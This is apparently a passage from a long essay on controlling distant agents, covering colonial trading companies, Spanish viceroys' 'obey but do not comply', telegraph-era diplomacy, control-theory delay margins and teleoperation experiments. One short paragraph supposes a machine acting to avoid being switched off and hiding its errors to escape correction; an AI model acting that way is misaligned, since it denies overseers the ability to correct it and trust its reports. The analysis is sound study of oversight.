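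Its English rival had the same trouble. Erikson and Bearman (2006), in *Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade*, put the distance between London and the company's operations in Asia at six to eight months, so that years could pass before a reported offence led to a punishment. Some simple algebra shows what this does to a threat of dismissal. Suppose that a servant's posting lasts *N* months, that cheating earns him *g* pounds a month, and that the post is worth *v* pounds a month more to him than his next best option. It takes *D* months for news of the cheating to reach London and for a dismissal to come back. Even if London always finds out, the threat deters him only if

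*v*(*N* − *D*) > *gD*.

With *D* at 14 months, the post has to be worth about 0.3 times what he could make by cheating if the posting lasts five years, and 1.4 times if it lasts two. The threat doesn't deter him in his last 14 months, because he would be gone before the letter arrived.

### Two companies and their servants

The English company first relied on oaths and bonds, sums that a servant would forfeit for breaking the rules. Edward Barlow, a first mate who sailed for it in 1682, recalled having to give a bond of £500 or £1,000 as well as his oath. He left it to people's consciences how they had kept that oath. He later became a private trader himself.

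Hejeebu (2005), in *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company*, asks which parts of the servants' contract made them trade for the company as well as on their own account. Salaries and bonds did little. The right to trade privately and the threat of dismissal were effective together, because the servants used company resources for their own business and lost access to them if dismissed. In terms of the inequality, the company raised *v* by letting its servants get rich while they worked for it.

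Erikson and Bearman give the company less credit for finding a solution. They reconstructed the routes of 4,572 voyages between 1601 and 1833, with more than 26,000 links between ports, and looked at how the network changed. After the company withdrew from trade between Asian ports around 1680, its captains took up that trade for themselves, using cargo space that the company allowed them. They stayed in Asia for extra rounds of buying and selling, so ships came home late. The charges for delay may have taken as much as 36 per cent of profits in a sailing season. The directors complained constantly, which suggests that they had not planned this.

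Yet the disobedient captains connected markets that had barely been in contact, and the company ended up with a better network than its directors had ordered. This supports loose control only in hindsight, and it does not show that the captains had any right to disobey. For much of the period, the company could hardly remove them, because it leased its ships and the owners could sell a captaincy or leave it to an heir. By Bodin's standard, the directors had given away a power they needed to keep. They fixed this only in the 1780s, after conquest in India had given the company far greater resources.

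The Dutch company controlled its servants more tightly by running its Asian trade through Batavia. In a 1996 article, the sociologist Julia Adams used agency theory and an analysis of the company's networks to explain why this control later failed in the Dutch East Indies. She argues that the network had kept servants dependent, because a servant who had made an illicit fortune still had to get it home and the company controlled the usual routes. Erikson and Bearman report that Adams attributes the breakdown to the growth of the English company, which gave Dutch servants other ways to send money to Europe. These better alternatives could raise *g* and lower *v* even if the directors' rules stayed the same.

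Adams also warns, in Fassotte's summary, that a principal who gives a subordinate military or political power may create a rival principal. Batavia had soldiers, made treaties and waged war. Bodin would have told the directors to keep those powers for themselves.

Besides money, monitoring and social bonds helped keep people obedient. *Agents with Principles* (Wezel and Ruef, 2017) uses the records of more than half a million Dutch company seafarers to examine what reduced desertion between 1700 and 1796. Monitoring reduced it while the company kept private trade subordinate to its chain of command, but social bonds among the men worked better when the company put private trade first. The company went bankrupt in 1799, and people said that it had "perished under corruption", though *A Colonial Tragedy* adds that corruption was not the only cause.

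### "I obey but do not comply"

Spain gave its distant officials a lawful way to disobey. *Autoridad y flexibilidad en la burocracia imperial española* (Phelan, 2018, a translation of a 1960 article) describes how a viceroy who received a harmful royal order could declare "I obey but do not comply". The viceroy thereby acknowledged the king's authority but took responsibility for postponing the order until the king knew the local facts. The reasoning came from Roman law, which held that a prince cannot will an injustice, so an unjust order must result from poor information.

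The official had to justify himself at once to the Council of the Indies, the body in Spain that oversaw the colonies. The Council could reissue or amend the order, and the official could then suspend it again. If he misjudged the Council's patience, he risked anything from a reprimand to prison. Phelan's main example is a pair of decrees from 1601 and 1609 that would have sharply reduced the labour demanded of Mexico's Indians, whose numbers had collapsed in an epidemic. Officials in Mexico expected the decrees to cause famine in the cities and did not carry them out.

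In principle, this arrangement solves Rousseau's problem fairly well. The king does not have to will in advance whatever his viceroy decides, because the viceroy can only postpone an order and the final decision is still made in Spain. But an official who can suspend the same order repeatedly effectively makes the final decision, and Phelan accepts that some officials hoped unwelcome orders would lapse through bureaucratic inertia.

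Who postpones an order also matters. In 1679, the Crown ordered the release of all enslaved Indians and their children. The high court in Manila responded with the traditional formula and objected that such orders went against natural law, according to Andrés Reséndez's history *The Other Slavery*, quoted in Far Outliers (2025). In both Mexico and Manila, the people whom the order would have helped had no part in the decision to suspend it. Officials who claimed special local knowledge in their letters may have been defending a local interest, and a reader in Madrid would have had trouble telling the difference.

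The Council's best protection was having several correspondents. Viceroys, judges, treasury officials and bishops all wrote to Spain separately, and the Crown gave them overlapping duties so that they would watch one another. In the English company, by contrast, ships' officers carried the reports that merchants in Asia wrote, and Erikson and Bearman suspect that months at close quarters made it easier for the officers to collude.

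### What the telegraph changed

In November 1878, the British colonial secretary, Michael Hicks Beach, feared that his high commissioner in southern Africa, Bartle Frere, was about to start a war with the Zulu kingdom. The cabinet did not want one. "I cannot really control him without a telegraph," Hicks Beach told the prime minister, and added that he was not sure he could with one. No telegraph cable yet reached southern Africa. Frere issued an ultimatum in December, and British troops invaded in January. The government recalled Frere in 1880, long after the war had ended.

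Hicks Beach's doubt was reasonable. The historian David Paull Nickles finds in *Under the Wire* (2003) that the telegraph moved decisions from envoys to foreign ministries but left envoys some influence, since they still chose what to report and how to describe it. The cable shortened *D* without closing the gap in knowledge. It also left less time to cool off. In November 1861, an American warship seized two Confederate envoys from a British mail steamer, and the news took 19 days to reach London because the first Atlantic cable had failed. Britain and the United States came close to war but settled the matter. Some people at the time thought that a working cable would have led to war, though this can't be tested.

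### Does authority decay with distance?

The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* argues that jurisdiction "begins to decay with distance" once facts can change before instructions arrive, and that distance ends empires. Edmund Burke made a similar case to the British parliament in March 1775, weeks before the American Revolutionary War began. He said that with three thousand miles of ocean between Britain and its colonies, "no contrivance can prevent the effect of this distance in weakening government".

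Spain ruled much of the Americas for about three centuries without a telegraph and, according to Phelan, without relying heavily on military force. Saylor Academy's *Spain and America* traces the empire's break-up to the collapse of the monarchy in 1808, when French troops invaded Spain. The distance across the Atlantic had not changed, so it cannot explain the timing. Most of Britain's colonies became independent after 1945, by which time London could telephone its governors. Phillips and Sharman agree that distance made agents far harder to control, but they find that chartered companies with their own armies often did better overseas than sovereign states. Sharman argues that some important features of European sovereignty first developed to meet the needs of overseas empire and came back to Europe later.

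The decay claim is much stronger as a claim about control. The Mexican labour decrees and the Manila order were valid law but had little effect where they were meant to apply. Burke himself thought the remedy was to ask for less. He said that the Ottoman sultan governs with a loose rein so that he can govern at all, and that Spain does much the same. Open refusal is rare when a ruler rarely insists on obedience. Even rebels could revolt without challenging the king's title. *Resistance as a service to restore good government* describes armed revolts in the Spanish kingdoms as a way to show the king that his subjects were badly governed. Authority lasted for centuries partly because rulers left so much of it unused, but this did not help people who needed a decree enforced.

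### From governors to machines

Of the remedies, dismissal has the best record, provided that the post was worth keeping, and bonds have the worst. Audits were useful in Spain's empire, where a judge heard complaints against officials at the end of their terms and inspectors could arrive mid-term, though Phelan's evidence for this is a historian's judgment rather than a measurement. Rotation stops officials from forming local ties, but it shortens *N*, which weakens the threat of dismissal, and each newcomer has to learn the place. Shared training makes an agent more likely to do what the principal would have asked without being told.

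The sociologist Law (1986), in *On the Methods of Long Distance Control*, lists three means of control: documents, devices and training. He wanted to know how a few people in Lisbon could influence events on the far side of the world. He argues that their envoys had to be able to travel, survive, exert force and come home without the journey changing them. The Portuguese carrack, a large armed merchant ship, had high wooden castles that made it very hard for small boats to board, and a hold big enough for it to cross open ocean with few stops. Ideally, Law writes, the periphery would respond to the centre "as it were mechanically".

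A machine comes closer to this ideal than any sailor, so some of the old remedies work better on it. JPL keeps a full-size twin of Perseverance in California and can test manoeuvres on it, whereas no company could test an order on a copy of a captain. Engineers can also read a machine's logs and software without relying on its good faith. Both advantages shrink if the machine learns, because its behaviour may drift away from its twin's, and engineers may be unable to predict what a trained model will do even if they can read every number in it. Copying also adds a risk, since a thousand copies of one program will tend to make the same mistake, whereas only some English captains cheated.

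The threat of dismissal works less well on a machine than on a servant. The inequality depends on the servant having something to lose, and a machine may have nothing that corresponds to *v*. In that case, switching it off would remove it, but the threat of doing so would not deter it. If a machine did act to avoid being switched off, the threat would also give it a reason to hide its errors, as the threat of dismissal did for the merchants of Surat. A principal can still use penalties to deter the people and companies that build and run the machine, as long as some court or regulator can reach them.

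Human agents could also recognise when an order was out of date. A viceroy could suspend such an order and write home. A machine that responds mechanically will carry out an outdated correction exactly as sent, and the harm depends on how late the correction is and how fast the original error has been growing.

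## How much delay can a control loop bear?

A late correction can do harm even if the original error isn't growing. In a shower where water takes ten seconds to get from the tap to the shower head, someone who finds the water cold turns the tap towards hot, feels no change, and turns it further. Ten seconds later the water scalds him, so he turns the tap back just as far and ends up freezing. He overshoots each time because he is responding to water that left the tap ten seconds earlier.

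He can avoid this by correcting more slowly. If he corrects a fraction *k* of the error he feels each second, and the delay is *T* seconds, the temperature settles as long as *kT* is less than π/2, or about 1.57. With a ten-second delay, he must correct less than 16 per cent a second. For a loop that runs to the Moon and back, the limit is about 61 per cent a second, and for Mars at its nearest, about 26 per cent a minute. However long the delay, some rate of correction is slow enough, because the cold water gets no colder while he waits.

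### Errors that grow by themselves

A stick balanced on a palm tolerates less delay, because the further it leans, the faster it tips. Engineers call a system unstable if a small uncorrected error grows by itself. In the simplest case, the error grows in proportion to its size, so an error of *x* becomes *x*·*e*ᵖᵀ after *T* seconds, where *p* is the growth rate and *e* is about 2.72. The error grows by a factor of *e* every 1/*p* seconds, a period called the e-folding time.

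The delay of the whole loop, *T*, is the time from when a camera takes a picture to when a command based on that picture takes effect. A correction that exactly matches the error in the picture will be too small, because the error will have grown by a factor of *e*ᵖᵀ by then.

Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, give the growth rate *p* for a light upright stick as the square root of *g*/*l*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *l* is two-thirds of the stick's length. Short sticks therefore tip faster than long ones and are harder to balance. On the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth of the Earth's, a light mast ten metres tall has a *p* of about 0.5 per second, so its e-folding time is about two seconds.

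Suppose a robot on the Moon has to keep this mast upright by moving its base, using commands sent from Earth. The round trip takes 2.56 seconds on average, during which a lean grows by a factor of 3.6. On Mars at its nearest, the round trip takes 364 seconds. An error growing at the same rate would increase by a factor of about 10⁷⁹ in that time, so the mast would fall long before a correction arrived.

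### The delay margin

A controller's delay margin is the largest delay such that it keeps the system stable for every delay from zero up to that value. Some controllers have larger margins than others, so engineers also look for the largest margin that any controller could achieve. Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist (2018), in *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation*, report the answer that Middleton and Miller found in 2007. If a system has exactly one growing error, which grows steadily at rate *p*, and there is no further complication, the maximum is

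*T*max = 2/*p*.

For the mast, the delay limit is four seconds. A signal can travel to the Moon and back within that limit, leaving 1.4 seconds for computing and deciding. The shortest round trip to Mars takes 91 times as long as the limit.

A rough calculation shows where the 2 comes from. Suppose that the error is *x* and is changing at a steady rate *v*. The operators see the error as it was *T* seconds ago, which was *x* − *vT*. If they push back in proportion to what they see, with strength *k*, then

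*v* = *px* − *k*(*x* − *vT*), or *v*(1 − *kT*) = −(*k* − *p*)*x*.

For the error to shrink, *v* and *x* must have opposite signs. This requires *k* to be greater than *p*, since a weaker push cannot overcome the growth. It also requires *kT* to be less than 1, since a stronger push overcorrects. Both conditions can hold only if *T* is less than 1/*p*. If *p* is 0.5 per second, *T* must be less than two seconds, but a signal takes longer than that to travel to the Moon and back.

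The operators can tolerate a longer delay by also pushing against the rate of change they see, with strength *d*. The requirement *kT* < 1 then relaxes to *kT* < 1 + *d*. But *d* has to stay below 1, because otherwise a sudden jolt would come back round the loop at least as strong as before. As *d* approaches 1, the longest tolerable delay approaches 2/*p*.

Middleton and Miller proved that no other linear time-invariant controller can beat this limit. Such a controller doubles its correction when the error doubles and follows the same rule at all times. Most textbook controllers work this way.

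The limit requires the e-folding time, in which the error grows by a factor of 2.72, to be more than half the total loop delay. If signal travel accounts for the whole delay, the e-folding time must be longer than the one-way delay.

| Where the machine is | Round-trip delay | e-folding time must exceed | Doubling time must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On Earth, reached through a geostationary satellite | 0.48 s | 0.24 s | 0.17 s |
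| The Moon (average) | 2.56 s | 1.28 s | 0.89 s |
| Mars at its nearest | 6 min 4 s | 3 min 2 s | 2 min 6 s |
| Mars at its farthest | 44 min 35 s | 22 min 18 s | 15 min 27 s |
| Voyager 1 on November 18, 2026 | 48 h | 24 h | 16 h 38 min |

Some remote correction is therefore possible even over long distances. If a temperature error on a Mars lander doubled every hour, engineers on Earth could in theory correct it through this loop, provided they had continuous contact, but they could not respond in time to stop a rover from tipping over.

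### Poor views and shaky measurements

The delay limit falls if the operators watch the system from a bad position. Leong and Doyle show that a person looking at a low point on a stick may see that point stand still while the stick swings. The limit then also depends on *z*, the rate at which such hidden movements occur. When *z* is greater than *p*, the limit that Ringh and colleagues use for their examples is 2/*p* − 2/*z*.

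If the camera on the Moon follows a point one-third of the way up the mast, *z* is about 1.4 times *p*, and the longest tolerable delay drops from 4 seconds to 1.2. Operators on Earth can no longer balance the mast, even though the signal delay hasn't changed. A tilt sensor, or a camera aimed higher up, would restore the longer limit.

Balancing the mast is difficult even within the margin. Leong and Doyle prove that, in the worst case, any controller of this kind amplifies measurement errors by at least *e*ᵖᵀ. If the measured position of the mast wobbles by one centimetre at the worst possible rhythm, the mast will sway by at least 3.6 centimetres. At the four-second limit, it will sway by at least 7.4 centimetres. Engineers can design the controller to reduce the sway at one rhythm, but the sway then gets worse at another. Leong and Doyle call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down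 one side makes the other rise.

### Predicting across the delay

The delay margin is a strict test because it requires the same controller to cope with every delay from zero up to the limit. Operators who know that the delay is always exactly 2.56 seconds don't need a controller that also works at one second. They can take the latest picture, add the effect of the commands still on their way, calculate what the error will be when the next command arrives, and send the correction for that error.

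Engineers call this predictor feedback. *An LMI Condition for the Robustness of Constant-Delay Linear Predictor Feedback* (2019) reports that it can control unstable systems even when the delay is large. Ringh and colleagues report in *An analytic interpolation approach to stability margins with emphasis on time delay* (2019) that engineers can design controllers for any maximum delay chosen in advance if the controller need not be linear and time-invariant. The 2/*p* limit therefore applies to a common type of controller, and better methods can get past it, though no method can get past the limit on how fast a signal can travel.

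But a prediction depends on an accurate model, and the effect of a mistake in the model grows along with the error. If the operators' figure for *p* is 1 per cent too low, their forecast for a lean on the Moon will be 1.3 per cent too low, which hardly matters. For a system on Mars with the same growth rate, the forecast will be too low by a factor of six.

The delay may also differ from what the operators assume. Most published methods of predictor feedback assume that the controller knows the delay exactly at every moment. *Delay-Robustness of Linear Predictor Feedback Without Restriction on Delay Rate* (2012) called studies of what happens otherwise "rather scarce", and gave conditions under which the method still works. This is less of a problem in deep space, where engineers can calculate a signal's travel time very accurately. Delays over the public internet are much shorter but less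 regular.

No one can predict a disturbance that happens after the latest picture was taken. If something knocks the mast, its lean grows for the whole round trip before any correction can arrive. The size of the error depends on the delay and on how much the operators learn from each message.

### How many bits does control need?

If the error grows by a factor *a* in each time step, the operators' uncertainty about it grows by the same factor. A message that can take *M* values lets them narrow the range of possible errors to one part in *M*. They can keep up only if *M* is greater than *a*, so the link has to carry at least log₂ *a* bits per step. Kawan and Yüksel (2019), in *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints*, trace the earliest versions of this result, the data-rate theorem, to Wong and Brockett and to Baillieul. If a system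 has several growing errors, the bit rates they require add up.

Sahai and Mitter show in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* how little information can be enough to stabilize a system. In their example, *a* is 1.5, and an unpredictable disturbance shifts the error by up to 0.5 in either direction at each step. The machine sends the operators one bit indicating whether the error is positive, and they always reply with a push of 1.5 in the opposite direction.

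Suppose the error is somewhere between 0 and 2. After one step it grows to between 0 and 3, and the disturbance widens the range to between −0.5 and 3.5. The push then shifts the range to between −2 and 2. The same reasoning works for negative errors, so the error always stays between −2 and 2, although the operators never learn how large it is.

This simple scheme fails if disturbances are usually small but occasionally huge. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, solved this by having the machine use some of its messages to report whether the error is still within the expected range. If it isn't, the controller searches ever larger ranges until it finds the error again. They proved that ⌊*a*⌋ + 1 distinct messages, the whole-number part of *a* plus one, are both necessary and sufficient. When *a* is 1.5 the machine needs two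 messages, or one bit, and when *a* is 2.9 it needs three.

The control loop can also tolerate some lost messages. When *a* is 1.5, the link can lose about four in ten if the losses are spread out evenly enough. Long gaps are harder to tolerate because the error grows throughout them.

A noisy link is harder to judge. Engineers usually describe it by its capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry data reliably if the receiver can wait. Sahai and Mitter show that a link with enough capacity can still be unable to stabilise a system. While the receiver waits to correct a garbled message, the effect of the error grows by a factor of *a* at every step, so the chance that the error is still uncorrected has to fall faster than its effect grows.

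For the mast, log₂ *a* is 0.72 bits per second. Almost any radio link can carry that much, so bandwidth would not stop operators from balancing it. Finding out what else was happening around the mast is a separate task that would need far more data.

### What delay costs when the link is good enough

Kostina and colleagues prove that a constant delay does not change the number of messages needed for stability, and Sahai and Mitter reach a similar conclusion. The delay does make the error larger. *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (2024) gives an exact formula for the smallest worst-case error that a controller can guarantee. If each disturbance is at most *w*, the delay is *T* steps and the link carries *R* bits per step, this error is

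*w* × [1 + *a* + *a*² + … + *a*ᵀ⁻¹ + *a*ᵀ/(2ᴿ − *a*)].

The last term comes from the limited data rate, and the others come from the delay alone. Sahai and Mitter's example corresponds to a delay of one step, because the operators learn about each disturbance only after it has acted. The table shows how the same system behaves as the delay grows.

| Delay | Worst error with one bit per step | Worst error with unlimited data |
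|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 steps | 3.5 | 1.25 |
| 6 steps | 21.8 | 10.4 |
| 11 steps | 172 | 85.5 |

All these systems are stable in the mathematical sense, because the error never exceeds a fixed limit. But a limit of 172 is useless if the machine breaks when the error reaches 20. *Interplay Between Transmission Delay, Average Data Rate, and Performance* (2017) finds that a longer delay requires a higher data rate for the same performance, and also worsens the best achievable performance. With a delay of 11 steps, even unlimited data leaves an error of 85.5, far larger than the error with a single bit and a delay of one step.

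For a growth rate of 0.5 per second on Mars, the loop could in theory still be stable if the delay were constant and perfectly known. But the guaranteed limit on the error would be at least 10⁷⁸ times the size of a disturbance, so the guarantee would be useless.

### Stabilising the machine on the spot

If *a* is less than 1, errors shrink by themselves. With *a* at 0.5 and the same disturbances as before, the error cannot exceed 1, even if the operators never send a command. Ringh and colleagues note that a system that is stable by itself has an infinite delay margin, because it stays stable even with a controller that does nothing.

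Engineers can therefore put a tilt sensor, a computer and a motor on the robot, so that the control loop that keeps the mast upright is only a few metres long. The operators on Earth then control a stable machine and decide only where the mast should stand. The same design would work on Mars.

Robot builders divide control in this way over much shorter distances. Zhao, Paine and colleagues (2015), in *Stability and Performance Limits of Latency-Prone Distributed Feedback Controllers*, studied robots in which one part of the controller resists movement, like a shock absorber, and another pulls the joint towards its target, like a spring. Stability was very sensitive to delay in the shock-absorbing part, but much less so to delay in the spring-like part. They recommend running the shock-absorbing part close to the joint and the spring-like part on a slower central computer.

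Advance warning also reduces the error that delay causes. The *T* in the error formula is the delay minus the controller's warning time. If the warning is at least as long as the delay, the terms that come from delay alone disappear. For example, a bend in a planned route can be on the operators' map a day before the machine gets there, so a 20-minute delay does no harm. The operators have no such warning of a stone that rolls onto the route.

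Nakahira, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures*, looked for this division between slow planning and fast correction in people. Volunteers used a steering wheel to follow a winding trail on a screen while a motor jolted the wheel to simulate bumps. They could see the bends coming but not the bumps. When they faced both at once, their error was roughly the sum of their errors with each alone. The match was loose, with a correlation of 0.57, but it supports treating planning and correction as separate loops.

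The slow loop can also help with safety. *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* describes a four-legged robot walking on stepping stones. Its designers could build the rule against missing a stone into the slower route planner, the fast controller or both. With the rule in both, the robot missed no stones in 140 steps. It failed five times with the rule only in the fast controller and six times with the rule only in the planner. The numbers are small and the experiment did not involve a distant operator, but the results are a reason not to leave safety entirely to the machine's fast controller.

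Local stabilisation has two limitations. First, the operators must still be patient, because, like the man in the shower, they can make a stable machine swing about by correcting it too eagerly. Second, the system tolerates delay only while the on-board loop works. If the motor on the mast fails, the e-folding time returns to two seconds, and operators working with a Mars delay will learn of the failure only after the mast has fallen.

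### What the theorems leave out

The formulas assume linear systems, in which doubling the push doubles the effect. Real machines behave this way only within limits. A robot balancing a mast can move the base only so fast, so beyond a certain lean it can no longer keep the mast from falling. Kawan and Yüksel stress that for nonlinear systems, returning to a target from nearby and returning to it from anywhere are fundamentally different problems. Linear approximations work well for the first and hardly at all for the second. In 2019, Ringh and colleagues described the general problem of finding the maximum delay margin as unsolved even for linear systems.

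The formulas also need a value for *p*. Engineers can measure it for a mast, but it is much less clear what they would measure for an AI agent that spends its owner's money or edits software. The agent's mistakes may build on one another, so it makes sense to catch them early, as with the mast. But a calculated delay margin of three hours for such an agent would be only an analogy.

A more basic gap is that the theorems take the goal as given. They start from an error that an engineer has already defined as the difference between what the machine does and what it should do. The Martian digger that failed the tracking condition was stable. It kept to its course and speed when left alone, so its delay margin was infinite, but it would still have run over an astronaut who had fallen in its path. The operator on Earth was limited by the time the digger needed to reach the astronaut, and making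 the digger more stable would not have lengthened that time.

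## What does distance do to the people at the controls?

The theorems about delay describe an ideal controller, which never gets tired or confused. In the early 1960s, while NASA was planning its first soft landings on the Moon, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began testing how well people control a machine that responds late.

### Move and wait

In *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, Sheridan and Ferrell (1963) asked volunteers to pick up a small block with a mechanical hand that could slide in two directions and grasp. The hand followed their movements either immediately or after a delay of 1.0, 2.1 or 3.2 seconds.

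Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, found that most operators, without being told to, made a movement, stopped, waited to see where the remote hand had ended up, and then made the next one. This "move-and-wait" strategy keeps the loop stable because operators see the effect of each correction before making another, whereas those who keep moving during the delay can overcorrect. It works only if the scene stays still during the wait, so an operator could not use it to save a falling mast.

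The strategy also makes completion times predictable. Sheridan and Ferrell's prediction uses the time the task takes without delay, *t*₀, the number of corrective movements, *N*, the operator's reaction time, *r*, which they set at 0.2 seconds, and the round-trip delay, *D*. In its simplest form, the completion time is

*t* = *t*₀ + *N*(*r* + *D*).

If picking up a block takes six seconds without delay (*t*₀) and needs five corrections (*N*), the same task on the Moon takes 6 + 5 × (0.2 + 2.56), or about 20 seconds. On Mars it takes half an hour when the planet is nearest to Earth and three hours and 43 minutes when it is farthest. An experimenter can measure *t*₀ and *N* in a test without delay and use them to predict the time on Mars.

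Precise tasks need more corrections. Ferrell found that the number of waits rises linearly with the logarithm of the ratio of distance moved to permitted error. Each halving of the permitted error adds the same number of waits.

In *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, Black (1970) repeated Ferrell's test at MIT, replacing Ferrell's rudimentary device with an arm that could move in three directions and rotate about three axes. He delayed the picture by 3.5 seconds by running a videotape through two recorders whose heads were 67 centimetres apart. In 360 trials, three students stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and fitted a plate over a peg. Nobody had told them how to cope with the delay, but all three made a move, then waited to see the result before making the next.

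The tasks took about ten times as long with the delay as without it. Completion time rose almost in a straight line with the number of waits, and each wait added slightly more than 3.5 seconds, as the formula predicts. With the delay, the students carried objects across the table in a few large moves and spent a larger share of their time on the final alignment. When they fitted the plate over the peg, a smaller hole made no clear difference without delay but slowed them significantly with it.

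An earlier MIT experiment showed a similar pattern with longer delays. In *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, McCandlish (1967) had three people, including himself, use knobs to steer a pair of jaws on a computer screen and put a block into a hole. Their average time was 85 seconds without delay, 122 with a delay of 3.2 seconds, 180 with 8 seconds and 259 with 12.8 seconds. Each second of delay added about 14 seconds overall, with a steeper increase at the longest delays. Most people began by moving very slowly to avoid mistakes, but soon gave in to a desire to "get things done".

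### Where 300 and 700 milliseconds come from

Designers of remote driving and remote surgery systems want to know how much delay operators can tolerate before they have to stop and wait. Two common answers are 300 and 700 milliseconds.

In a 2014 experiment by Xu, Perez and colleagues, sixteen medical students cut tissue and drove needles on a surgical simulator, with delays between zero and one second in random order. All of them judged delays of up to 300 milliseconds to be safe. The researchers concluded that 600 to 700 milliseconds was acceptable only for simple, low-risk procedures, and fewer than a fifth of the students accepted 800 or more. These limits describe what people would accept. Completion times and errors rose gradually with the delay, with no sudden collapse in performance at either limit.

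An older surgical limit of 330 milliseconds is also a judgment. It comes from a trial in which the French surgeon Jacques Marescaux and colleagues removed a pig's gall bladder by remote control while the delay rose from 20 to 551 milliseconds. *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, a study of remote surgery, points out that the trial report gave no statistics on how performance declined. In operations on people, surgeons have stayed well below the limit. A Canadian team led by Mehran Anvari performed 22 operations between hospitals 400 kilometres apart, with delays of 135 to 140 milliseconds and no major complications during surgery. These operations show that a delay of about 140 milliseconds is workable, but they don't test the 330-millisecond limit.

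For robots, Penin and Matsumoto (2002), in *Teleoperation With Time Delay*, credit Ferrell and his co-workers with finding that operators could not keep hand and eye coordinated during continuous control when the delay was 0.3 seconds. This must have been a different experiment from the one with the block, where the shortest delay was one second.

*The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), a study of people driving a mobile robot, supports a similar figure. Drivers first slowed down significantly, and first strayed significantly further from the path, at delays between 200 and 300 milliseconds. They slowed deliberately to keep control. But the analysis covers only ten people at six levels of delay, so it could easily have missed a smaller effect at shorter delays. The drivers' errors also kept growing as the delay increased, which suggests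 a gradual decline more than a threshold.

McCandlish's results show why no single figure can hold for every task. Two of his three subjects could not detect a delay of 0.27 seconds and did not believe there was one. The jaws moved so slowly that they covered only 1.6 millimetres in that time, and the hole was more than five millimetres wider than the block. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 4.2 metres in 0.3 seconds, enough to put it in the wrong lane during a turn. Designers should therefore compare the distance a machine covers during the delay with the room it has for error.

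People can shorten the distance a robot travels between corrections by driving more slowly. Suppose a robot can safely travel 20 centimetres between corrections and its driver reacts in 0.2 seconds. Its top safe speed is one metre per second without delay, 40 centimetres per second with a delay of 0.3 seconds, and seven centimetres per second if the driver is on Earth and the robot is on the Moon. Journey time then rises linearly with the delay, as it does when people move and wait. *Models of the effect of teleoperation transmission delay on robot movement time* derives a linear relation for a robot on a straight path, and Scholcover and Gillan found one experimentally in 2018 for a more complex tracking task.

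As delay grows, people first slow down, then start to pause between movements. *Determining the Threshold* puts this change at 1.5 to 2.0 seconds. Twelve men guided a robot arm through a series of gates, with delays of up to 2.5 seconds. Beyond 1.5 seconds they moved and paused, which preserved their accuracy but took longer. When they had only 90 seconds to finish, accuracy tended to get much worse beyond the same point, and some didn't finish in time. These delays came on top of a video delay of a quarter to half a second, so even the "zero" condition may have been past the 300-millisecond mark, and the experiment doesn't show when performance begins to suffer.

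### Predictive displays

Engineers can reduce operators' waiting by showing them where the machine is about to be. Sheridan (1984) describes a display that draws a computer model of the arm over the delayed video. The model responds to the controls at once and shows where the real arm will be when the command reaches it. If the operator stops moving the controls for one round-trip delay, the video catches up with the model.

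Sheridan reports that with delays of one to three seconds, the display reduced completion times "by 50-150 percent". No time can fall by more than 100 per cent, so he presumably meant a percentage of the shorter time, which would mean the display saved between a third and three-fifths of the original time. In *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, he explains that the display lets operators move further with confidence before they stop to check, which saves several waits. If picking up the block on the Moon needs two waits instead of five, it takes 11.5 seconds instead of 20.

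Like predictor feedback, the display cannot account for a disturbance that happens after the latest picture was taken. The operator of the Martian digger would see its predicted position drawn on ground that looks empty, because the picture of the fallen astronaut would still be on its way to Earth.

Touching things is also difficult. Penin and Matsumoto warn that if the model is slightly wrong, a command may have no effect or may press the arm hard against an object. They recommend making the arm compliant, so that it gives way a little when it meets resistance. Force feedback lets the operator feel the force through the control handle. However, Sheridan reports that in both theory and experiment, continuous force feedback destabilises the loop if it arrives late at the hand that is steering, because the handle pushes back against a movement the hand has already finished.

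Penin and Matsumoto also discuss what they call the Roseborough dilemma. If engineers had a perfect model of the arm and its surroundings, they could program the whole task in advance and would not need an operator. They reply that perfect models don't exist in practice, so the display is useful for giving approximate cues until the real picture arrives. For delays of several minutes, they consider the most accepted method to be supervisory control, in which the machine runs the fast feedback loops itself.

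### What a faster link does not restore

The camera caused some of the difficulty for Black's students. The television picture gave them little sense of depth, and they often lowered the peg in front of the hole or behind it. Without a delay, they could find the right position by moving the arm back and forth until it looked right, but they couldn't do this with a delay of 3.5 seconds. They also pressed the jaws against the table without feeling it. This stopped the arm from moving sideways, and they sometimes wasted several moves before they noticed.

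Sheridan says that operators very easily lose track of where a remote arm is and which way it is moving, because video gives them no peripheral vision. He suggests several camera views, or a wide one that includes the base of the arm. A faster link would not widen the view. The picture need not be continuous, though. McCandlish showed his subjects the scene for 0.6 seconds out of every 4.3, and two of the three adjusted reasonably well, although the task took longer.

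People find it harder to stay attentive as machines do more by themselves. When McCandlish gave his operators automatic routines for parts of the task, they still tended to want a picture to reassure themselves that the routines were working as intended. Those sessions were short, but in 2013 the engineer Mary Cummings and colleagues had people supervise several simulated uncrewed vehicles for four hours, with input needed only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. The participants were distracted almost half the time.

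Distraction did not always ruin their performance. The second-best participant was distracted for nearly a third of the session but kept switching his attention back to the task, and scored only one per cent below the best. This is encouraging for work in which problems can wait. But if a hazard develops in thirty seconds, an operator who looks up every two minutes will usually miss it, however fast the link is.

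Employers often hope to save labour by giving one person several machines. In 2003, the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a simple estimate of how many a person can handle. If a machine can work alone for a time *A* before its performance drops too far, and then needs attention for a time *B*, the limit is

1 + *A*/*B*.

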